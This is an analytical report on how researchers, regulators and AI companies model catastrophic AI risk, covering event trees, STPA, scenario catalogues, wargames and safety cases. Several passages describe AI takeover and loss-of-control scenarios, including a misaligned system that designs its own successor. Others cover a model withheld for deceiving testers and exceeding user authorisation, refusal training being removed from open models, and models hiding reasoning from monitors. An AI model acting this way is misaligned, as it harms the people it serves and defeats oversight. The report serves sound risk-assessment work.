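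If 300 of 1,000 simulation runs end in a catastrophe, 30% is how often the modeller's rules produce that outcome. It is the probability of a real catastrophe only if the rules and starting conditions match the world, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

The National Research Council's committee noted that the conditional probabilities in an event tree can come from complex simulations as well as from experts. An analyst could simulate five years of competition between companies, see how much testing they do by the end, and use that to estimate the chance that a dangerous model passes its tests. The tree would remain short enough for an outsider to check, and it would show where the simulation affects the answer.

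### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that were working. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding mistakes like this, where the danger comes from how the parts of a system control one another. Koessler and Schuett included it among their ten techniques for AI companies.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) sets out its basic terms. A controller is a person, an organisation or an algorithm that directs some process. It sends control actions to the process and receives feedback from it. The analysis has four steps:

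1. List the losses to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, not to take it, or to take it at the wrong time. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why a controller might do each of these things.

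Suppose one team at a company lets an AI agent work without human approval because the agent has passed its safety tests. A month later, another team gives the agent access to payment tools. The tests were accurate, both teams followed their rules, and the monitoring software works as designed. But nobody has tested the agent with payment tools, and the safeguards are now too weak for what it can do. An analyst who asks only which part might fail will find nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would ask when giving an agent a new tool is dangerous, and one answer is when the safety tests covered only its old tools.

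*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses a similar concern by requiring that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that the surrounding conditions and the state of the system can cause a loss even when every component in a control loop is operating properly.

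OpenAI's restart of its tests in July 2026 fits this pattern. The restart was the unsafe control action, and the missing feedback was news of what agents had done in May. An event tree can record that the staff response failed, while analysts using STPA look for why it failed and who needed to know.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published threat scenario for an advanced AI system and derived a list of unsafe control actions. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of companies' capability thresholds, tests and emergency procedures. He compared STPA only with unstructured analysis, so his findings aren't evidence that it would identify more causes than a carefully built fault tree. Identifying more causes also won't necessarily reduce accidents,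 especially if a company has no way to decide which ones to fix first.

STPA can't help with that decision because it produces no probabilities. A company with 200 unsafe control actions could use a short event tree to estimate which most often lead to serious harm. The estimates would be rough, but using them would be better than fixing the causes in the order the analysts happened to list them.

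### Harm that builds up gradually

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the *decisive* kind, the cause is an abrupt, very large event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In the *accumulative* kind, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

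Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens trust their governments less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps manage any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others worse. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it.

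An event tree that starts with the final shock leaves out most of what matters: the years of decline before it. Suppose a severe power failure happens once in ten years, and leads to collapse one time in 1,000 in a healthy society but one time in five in a badly weakened one. With these invented numbers, the decline raises the yearly risk of collapse from 0.01% to 2%, though power failures are no more common. Someone who looked only at the tree might spend all their money on the power grid, even though the decline caused the entire two-hundredfold increase.

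Kasirzadeh connects two subjects that many researchers treat separately by explaining how social harms from AI could become existential, but she doesn't establish how likely this is. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the idea. Societies have recovered from wars, famines and pandemics, so a supporter would have to explain why AI would weaken their ability to recover as well as do them more harm.

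In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a path without even a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people's interests. The changes can reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Carlsmith's tree leaves out this kind of path, in which no AI system has to seize power or deceive anyone.

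One objection is that people would notice and respond, since they would still have votes and property and could use AI advisers to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes and property may count for less once the state and the economy can run without the people who hold them. The disagreement is about whether people would act while they still had enough influence, and a tree with a single yes-or-no branch for "society responds" would hide how much depends on when they act.

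### Combining states instead of ordering events

When nobody can say which change will come first, analysts can describe the situations society might reach and leave out the path to them. In morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, they list the important factors and a few possible states for each. The grid below is an invented example for gradual disempowerment.

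| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Work done by AI | A little; about half; nearly all |
| Control of the leading AI systems | One company or country; a few; many |
| Main source of people's income | Wages; a mixture; state payments |
| People's political influence | Strong; weakened; in name only |

Four factors with three states each give 81 combinations. The analysts check every pair of states and rule out those that can't exist together. For example, most people can't live on wages if AI does nearly all the work, so excluding that pair removes nine combinations and leaves 72. Checking pairs instead of whole combinations takes only 54 comparisons. The method can also reveal a situation nobody had thought of, such as one where people are well off but have no political influence.

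The method shows which combinations are possible but not how likely each one is. If 18 of the 72 remaining combinations would be catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe isn't 25%, because some combinations are far more likely than others. The share of catastrophic combinations would also change if the analysts split a state in two.

Cross-impact analysis, another of Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques, adds probabilities. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in the 1960s. Experts estimate the chance of each development, then how that chance would change if each of the others happened. Suppose they give mass unemployment a 30% chance and a collapse of trust in elections a 20% chance, and think that mass unemployment would raise the chance of a collapse to 40%. The chance of both is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, so a collapse of trust would raise the chance of mass unemployment to 0.12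 / 0.2, or 60%. If the experts had instead estimated that last chance at 35%, at least one of their figures would have to be wrong.

These checks make the estimates more consistent, but the analysis can't give a reliable probability that many developments will happen together. Twenty developments require 380 judgements, one for each ordered pair, and even perfect judgements would not determine that probability. If three developments each have a 50% chance, and every pair has a 25% chance of happening together, the chance of all three could be anything from 0 to 25%. Gradual disempowerment depends on many changes happening together, so the analysis can't reliably estimate its probability, which is the number people most want to know.

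An analyst could still use simple trees for a narrower question, by drawing the same short tree for several situations in the grid, each starting with the same power failure or disputed election. This would produce conditional statements such as "if people's political influence exists in name only, a disputed election leads to permanent loss of control one time in five". The one in five would still be a judgement, but experts could discuss it without first agreeing on how likely that situation is, and a government could see which situations it most needs to avoid.

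## Written scenarios, exercises and catalogues of scenarios

Experts can estimate how likely a branch is only after someone has thought of it. Researchers have looked for possible branches by writing detailed stories, acting out crises and collecting scenarios published by others.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and the United States and China race to build more capable AI. By autumn 2027 the company's best system, Agent-4, does AI research far better than people. Staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it.

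The story splits in two at this decision. If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own aims, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. If the committee slows down, staff shut off Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning they can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point, so having two endings doesn't mean that each has a 50% chance. As an event tree, the story is one long path with a single branch point near the end. Suppose, for illustration, that ten events must happen before the committee meets, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The committee would then meet in only about 11% of futures, and the story doesn't describe the rest.

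A single path can still help someone build a tree, because the events in a dated story have to fit together. A writer who says a company runs thousands of copies of a system has to check whether the company could have enough computers by that date. Readers can also turn each event into a branch point by asking what else could have happened. The theft could fail, for example, or the staff could miss the evidence about Agent-4.

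### Grading the story

Kokotajlo and his colleagues later compared the early part of the story with real events and found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July 2026 they gave a preliminary update of "more like 75%".

A pace of 65% means the measures moved about 65% as far as predicted. If the story had a benchmark score rising from 50 to 90 and the real score reached 76, progress would be 26 points out of 40, or 65%. In the story, the committee's decision comes about 30 months after publication. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the decision would come after 46 months, in early 2029. At 75%, it would come after 40 months, in August 2028.

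Those dates assume that AI progress keeps the same pace relative to the story. But progress in the story speeds up sharply in 2027 because AI systems take over more of the research, and results from 2025 are little evidence about whether that will happen. If the real speed-up is weaker, the delay will grow.

Grading is a fair test of how well the writers judged the speed of progress over a year or so. It doesn't test whether a system like Agent-4 would be misaligned, whether staff would notice, what a committee would decide or whether AI systems could kill almost everyone. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed mostly about these later steps. A rival story could have the same benchmark scores in 2025 and end with safe, useful AI, and a good grade would support both equally.

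### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, started with human extinction as the outcome and asked how AI could cause it. They tried to defend the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet.

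They examined three pathways.

| Pathway | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Extinction is very unlikely, even if AI sets off a war that uses the world's arsenals |
| Engineered diseases | Extinction would be very hard to achieve because isolated groups could survive, but they could not rule it out |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Extinction would take a huge industrial effort, but they could not rule it out |

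The RAND team also identified four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. An analyst could use these as conditions under an AND gate, like the six in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The team assigned no probabilities to these four conditions.

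"Could not rule out" is a weak conclusion that people on both sides of the debate can easily overstate. The team did not find a scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, so the result doesn't show that extinction is likely. The result for nuclear war isn't very reassuring either, because a war that leaves survivors could still kill billions. In an event tree, that path would lead to a different end state, but still a catastrophe.

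The work's most useful implication is that slow pathways give people time to notice and respond, so an analyst should include several chances to stop the disaster. But the three pathways are not a complete list. An AI system could also combine two of them, and an analyst can infer little about the combination from conclusions about each one separately.

### A pre-mortem on terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained it in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette. The researchers count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI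 laws use the same thresholds.

Either condition is enough, so a cyberattack that hurts nobody could qualify. As with the MIT study's thresholds, readers could infer little about the likelihood of extinction from an estimate of how likely such an attack is.

Casper expects the attackers to use either a poorly protected closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's systems, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The type of model determines which safeguards an event tree can include.

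| Safeguard | Well-protected closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Available | Available |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Available | Users can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most |
| Monitoring requests and answers | Available | Users can run the model without it |
| Watching for suspicious users | Available | The developer can't see who is using the model |

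Casper thinks the full set of safeguards on a closed model is very strong, though not perfect. He also says Hugging Face has about 15,000 models that have been modified to stop refusing requests. If he is right, the first branch in a tree for AI-assisted terrorism should probably be the kind of model the attackers use, since later probabilities depend heavily on it.

Some of his predictions can be checked soon. He says open models reliably trail the best closed ones by about six months, so an open model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident has occurred.

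Casper's broader claim that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, which makes it a poor basis for a decision. If the chance of a major attack were a constant 5% a year, the chance of at least one would be 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. A government choosing how much to spend needs to know the yearly rate, and a pre-mortem can't supply it because the participants begin by assuming that the attack happens. Imagining the attack in detail may also make it seem more likely, as the experiments on vivid scenarios suggest. Casper describes the aim as making such incidents rarer and easier to endure.

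### Role-play exercises

The writer of a story decides what every character does, but in a role-play exercise (also called a tabletop exercise or wargame), different people play the governments, companies or attackers, and none of them controls the outcome. A player may refuse a deal that a writer would have had everyone accept. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 such exercises while preparing *AI 2027*.

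*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) reports on a larger series of 43 facilitated games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players lead countries and companies competing to develop AI. Players often reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. An analyst whose event tree has a branch for "countries sign an agreement" might add another for whether the agreement lasts after the first accusation of cheating.

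Exercises can also test a single step. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran at RAND and published in 2024. Teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, and others only the internet. The language models made little appreciable difference to whether the teams' plans were workable.

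That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but systems from 2026 are far more capable. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier plan or a different way to use the models. The exercise tested only planning, so an attack tree would still need separate probabilities for obtaining materials, making the weapon and using it.

An exercise with only a few teams can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a language model doubles a team's chance of producing a workable plan, from 20% to 40%. If an exercise compares four teams that have the model with four that don't, there is a 40% chance that the teams with the model will produce no more workable plans than the others.

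The probability of a rare outcome is even harder to estimate from games. If none of 20 games ended in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per game could still be 14%, because at that rate about 5% of 20-game series would have no catastrophe. This calculation also assumes that the games are independent, which they are not if they have the same facilitator and similar players. More games would narrow the range, but as with computer simulations, they would only measure how often the game ends badly. That may differ from the real probability, because the players know that nobody will really die and a few hours of play may have to represent several years. Games are therefore useful for finding branches to include in an event tree, but their results are poor estimates of the probabilities.

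### Ninety-five scenarios

Stories and games each add a few scenarios, but they don't show how many are still missing. One way to look for gaps is to collect all the scenarios people have already proposed. In *Solving the Right Problem*, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute describe a systematic review of existential threat models, which explain how AI could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and asked researchers to suggest documents the search had missed.

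According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, the team screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. These 58 documents contained 95 scenarios, which the team sorted into eight families:

- One uncontrolled system takes power.
- Several independent systems take power.
- A coordinated group of systems takes power.
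- People gradually hand over authority to AI and lose control.
- A totalitarian regime uses AI to stay in power.
- AI displaces workers and greatly increases inequality.
- People use AI to create inventions with fatal consequences.
- AI systems wage automated war.

RBC-Ukraine gives 60 scenarios for the first four families together, 1 for the next two and 3 for the last two. These add up to 64, not 95. One scenario also can't account for two families unless it belongs to both or one of them is empty. The totals for the whole review may be right, but the counts by group are too unreliable to show how the literature divides.

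The review team warns that even correct counts would not be probabilities. A hostile superintelligence isn't ten times as likely as a permanent dictatorship just because ten times as many people write about it. The counts also depend on which sources are searched. Many people who write for the Alignment Forum study misaligned AI, so a search there will probably find more takeover scenarios than a search of journals on war or dictatorship. An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, fills some of this gap by covering misuse of AI instead of takeover by it. Its examples include extinction-level war fought with AI that obeys its owners, a stable worldwide dictatorship, and small groups using automated research to develop superweapons.

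Requiring a complete path to catastrophe excludes documents that an analyst couldn't turn into an event tree anyway, because they name a danger without explaining how it would lead to catastrophe. But it also excludes documents that explain an early step well and leave the rest open, even though these could improve a branch in someone else's scenario.

A complete path also isn't necessarily plausible. In a 2026 review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil found a fragmented debate with bold but often unsubstantiated claims. They criticise speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points and growth models that assume ever faster progress. Collecting such claims makes them easier to compare but doesn't improve the evidence for them.

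Statisticians can estimate how many items a search has missed by comparing it with a second search. Suppose one team finds 60 scenarios, a second team finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it searched independently, it probably found about half of all scenarios. Its 40 scenarios would then imply a total of about 80. The two teams found 70 different scenarios, so about 10 are missing. In practice, both teams would read the same famous papers, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missing scenarios too low. The estimate also leaves out scenarios that nobody has written down yet.

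### Different ways to divide the same dangers

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort only scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed. They hope that presenting them to the public will build support for prevention. Their taxonomy excludes a takeover in which AI systems keep people alive. It also excludes a permanent dictatorship with a large, miserable population, which would count as existential in the 95-scenario review. Neither omission is a mistake, but the taxonomy is not a complete list of existential risks.

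*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers harms less severe than extinction as well. It traces the steps from hazard to harm for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and how far the harm spreads.

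The two lists only partly overlap. The review's first three families mostly correspond to sudden loss of control, its fourth to gradual loss of control, and automated war to geopolitical conflict. Environmental damage has no family of its own in the review, and inequality has no clear place among the six risks. The review's families differ mainly in who ends up with power, while some of the six risks are defined by the means of destruction. A story about an uncontrolled system spreading a disease would therefore fit one family in the review but two of the six risks.

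An analyst who used the six risks as branches would therefore count that story twice. Kasirzadeh also notes that writers use "risk" both for an unwanted event and for its cause. A catalogue could list "AI seizes power" alongside "developers do too little testing", even though the second may lead to the first. To avoid double counting, the analyst should limit each branch point to a single question, such as who controls the system. A later branch point can cover what means the system uses.

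Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tree in which the scenarios at each level are meant to exclude one another. Users enter how likely each scenario is and how likely it is to end in doom if it happens. They can then see how much their total probability of doom depends on each answer. This makes it easier to find where people disagree, which Carlsmith and Soares did by hand.

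A list of separate scenarios can also hide how harms combine. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes AI catastrophe as a possible polycrisis, in which several problems make each other worse. For example, inequality might weaken a government and leave it less able to prevent an automated war. That story could belong to two of the families in the review's scheme, or to neither.

Researchers compile catalogues of scenarios from reported incidents, laws, academic papers or workshops, and the choice of source affects what they can find. A catalogue of incidents has good evidence for each entry but can't include anything unprecedented. Workshop participants can propose unprecedented events, though with less evidence that they could happen. Analysts could combine these sources to get more branches for an event tree, as long as they record where each branch came from.

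### Taking turns with insurance underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to keep finding new scenarios and estimate the losses from each. They want to avoid what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened.

Their model is an American government programme for terrorism insurance. It gives insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, but would also ask how likely the event is. The procedure has six steps:

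1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. The agency could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how likely the event is and how large the losses would be.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
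6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

Each story has to specify the people and machines involved, what they do, and the order in which events lead to the catastrophe. The most useful stories include earlier points at which someone could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. An analyst can treat each of these as a branch point and compare the cost of prevention with the loss.

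### Why more stories could improve the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Writing stories moves events from the third class to the second before the world moves them to the first. In their basic insurance model, total losses up to time *t* are

*X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)*

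where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes by then and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If the number and size are independent, the average yearly loss is the frequency multiplied by the average loss per event. A fuller version adds a steady trend and small random changes between catastrophes.

The following invented example shows the benefit.

| Event | Class | True frequency a year | Loss per event | Average yearly loss |
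|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disrupt a large company | Observed | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | Imagined | 0.01 | $30 billion | $300 million |
| An event nobody has thought of | Unimagined | 0.002 | $100 billion | $200 million |

The true total is $600 million a year. An analyst who uses only past losses gets $100 million. Adding an accurate estimate for the power grid raises the figure to $400 million, and analysts might find the third event later by writing another story. Analysts can study different categories at the same time and add their average losses, even if the categories are related. To calculate the chance of an exceptionally bad year, they also need to know how the categories are related.

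The improvement depends on how often the underwriters think grid attacks happen. If they had estimated once in ten years instead of once in a hundred, the total would be $3.1 billion, which is $2.5 billion too high. The estimate from history alone was only $500 million too low. In this example, including the imagined grid attack brings the total closer to the truth only if the underwriters put its frequency below about once in 30 years.

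Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, so that a writer who has become attached to a plot doesn't also choose its probability. They think the process could reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency, because an underwriter who sees every step of an implausible story can give it little weight. But the terrorism programme mainly asks insurers for losses, not probabilities, so it is weak evidence that they can estimate probabilities. That is the harder task, because insurers know what it costs to close a city centre but have no claims records from which to estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes.

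Another difficulty is that a scenario can be so detailed that its probability is practically zero, as with a particular bomb on a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a given morning. The underwriter needs the frequency of all attacks similar enough to cause the same sort of loss. Someone has to decide which attacks to count, and two underwriters who decide differently will give different estimates for the same scenario.

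The model also assumes that nobody forgets an event once someone has observed or imagined it, and that the written record contains everything needed to estimate the loss. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the July 2026 attack show how easily this can fail. Old stories can also become misleading as AI systems and defences change, so the underwriters would have to revisit them as well as add new ones.

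The claim that the process improves estimates comes from this mathematical model, not from a trial with real underwriters. Researchers could start a trial by publishing dated stories and then counting how many later incidents match one of them. If eight of the next ten serious incidents matched a story, the writers would be covering most of the ordinary accidents. Ten incidents would still reveal very little about the rarest and largest events, which might not occur during the trial.

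## What regulators and companies use scenarios for

European rules already call for the largest AI companies to write scenarios and estimate the risks. Rules in American states are looser, and the documents companies publish in response mostly describe what their models can do.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet those duties, as the European Commission explains. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need it. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a sequence that resembles a risk assessment in engineering:

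1. Identify the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2).
3. Model the risk, which means specifying the pathways through which it could cause harm (Measure 3.3).
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if it is (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).

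Each step leaves companies a lot of freedom. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". An estimate can be a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", so a company could comply with the rule on format without building an event tree.

The methods for steps 3 and 4 must be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and defines best practice as whatever the companies themselves accept as best. It names no method and gives no test for whether a method qualifies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus among researchers on which methods are state-of-the-art either. One company could use a Bayesian network and another a list of unsafe control actions, and the EU's AI Office would have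 trouble comparing their reports. But a rule that named a method in 2025 might have locked companies into one that researchers had barely tested. An industry standard could eventually settle which methods qualify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

The probability from step 4 has a limited role in step 5. Companies normally sort each risk into tiers, which they must define by what a model can do and may also define by risk estimates. A company must consider its estimates when deciding whether to stop, but it is not required to stop at any particular probability.

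Two other requirements are closer to forecasting. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they may express this as a probability distribution. They must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for going ahead.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk" and publish their assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law, describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident.

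That wording sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. One person could call a 1 in 10 chance "foreseeable and material", and another could say the same of 1 in 10,000. The wording also covers only harm from a "single incident", so a thousand unrelated AI-assisted frauds costing $2 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they would total $2 billion. The gradual harms that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe may never produce an incident to count.

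New York's RAISE Act has a similar aim. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it requires large developers to write and disclose safety frameworks that address severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. These incident reports could be as useful to risk modellers as the frameworks, because they would provide some of the precursor data that AI lacks. More broadly, the workshop report finds that the rules it reviewed, including those in Europe and California, recommend risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined.

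### What companies publish

OpenAI published its framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and the European Code. The company says it models risks and estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. However, its published risk tiers list capabilities but no probabilities.

| Risk | What a model can do at Tier 2 | What a model can do at Tier 3 |
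|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give novices meaningful help in making known threats | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Loss of control | Match an expert on long tasks and reliably evade detection in a variety of tests | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and evade monitoring that can't rule this out |

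Each tier is roughly one branch point in a longer scenario. The biological tiers cover whether a novice could get useful help, but not how many novices would try, whether they could obtain materials or how many people would die. Readers therefore can't tell whether Tier 2 for cyberattacks is more or less dangerous than Tier 2 for biology. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

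Capability thresholds do let a company act quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Estimating the probability of a disaster first could have taken months. In September the company cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. The company could act on these observations without estimating how much harm the behaviour might cause.

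Other companies' plans have had a similar structure. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind plan in which reaching an "alert threshold" leads to a review by senior committees. Anthropic's policy at the time, which it rewrote in February 2026, called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. An affirmative case requires more than a threshold does because the company has to describe what could go wrong and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

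### Safety cases

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

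The proposed case covers containment, monitoring and training that discourages misbehaviour. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives further details. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause every run that depends on the case if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate it.

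OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The vetoes and reviews are still internal, so their value depends on whether senior staff are willing to delay the company's products.

Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases can't replace a risk model, because they aren't meant to list every scenario or estimate likelihood and severity. A safety case can, however, use a risk model as evidence. Suppose the company with AI agents in the earlier example claims that its agents will disrupt a critical service less than once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its event tree gives 0.0304 times a year, which supports the claim. Each branch then becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. Staff could plant unauthorised actions in the logs to check that monitoring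 misses only 20% of them, and run drills to check how often containment fails.

The tree also shows which errors would make the claim false. If containment fails twice as often as the drills suggest, the total rises to 0.0608, which is enough to do so, and anyone who doubts the claim should therefore check that failure rate first. If the other figures are right, the claim is also false once unauthorised actions exceed about 6.6 a year. The company can write that limit into the case as a condition for stopping, which is the kind of condition the European Code calls for. The tree can't support the separate claim that no important scenario is missing. The company would need to support that with a record of how it searched for scenarios and what outsiders found when they searched.

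Outside assessors have begun to examine some of these claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
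- If a model reasoned about doing so, monitors could detect it.

The last claim supports two of the others. If models can hide their reasoning, a clean test result and a clean record of internal use are both weaker evidence, because testers might have missed the behaviour in each. A safety case that treated the four claims as independent would therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

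### Why adding up scenarios gives a lower bound

Approval requires evidence about the total risk, which a list of scenarios rarely provides. If the listed scenarios don't overlap and the estimates are right, the sum of the estimates is a lower bound on the total risk, because any missing scenario can only add to it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought many current methods produce lower bounds for this reason.

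The sum is a lower bound only in the sense that the list leaves out some scenarios, and other errors can still make it too high. An analyst may count the same scenario under two headings, overestimate the probability of each item on a long list, as the Tel Aviv doctors did, or assume that defenders never respond.

To turn the sum into an upper bound, the analyst needs a cautious estimate for each listed scenario and another for everything that isn't listed. Suppose a regulator will accept a catastrophe rate of 10 in 10,000 a year. The best estimates for the listed scenarios add up to 4 in 10,000, and the cautious ones to 7 in 10,000. The system passes only if the cautious estimate for unlisted scenarios is less than 3 in 10,000.

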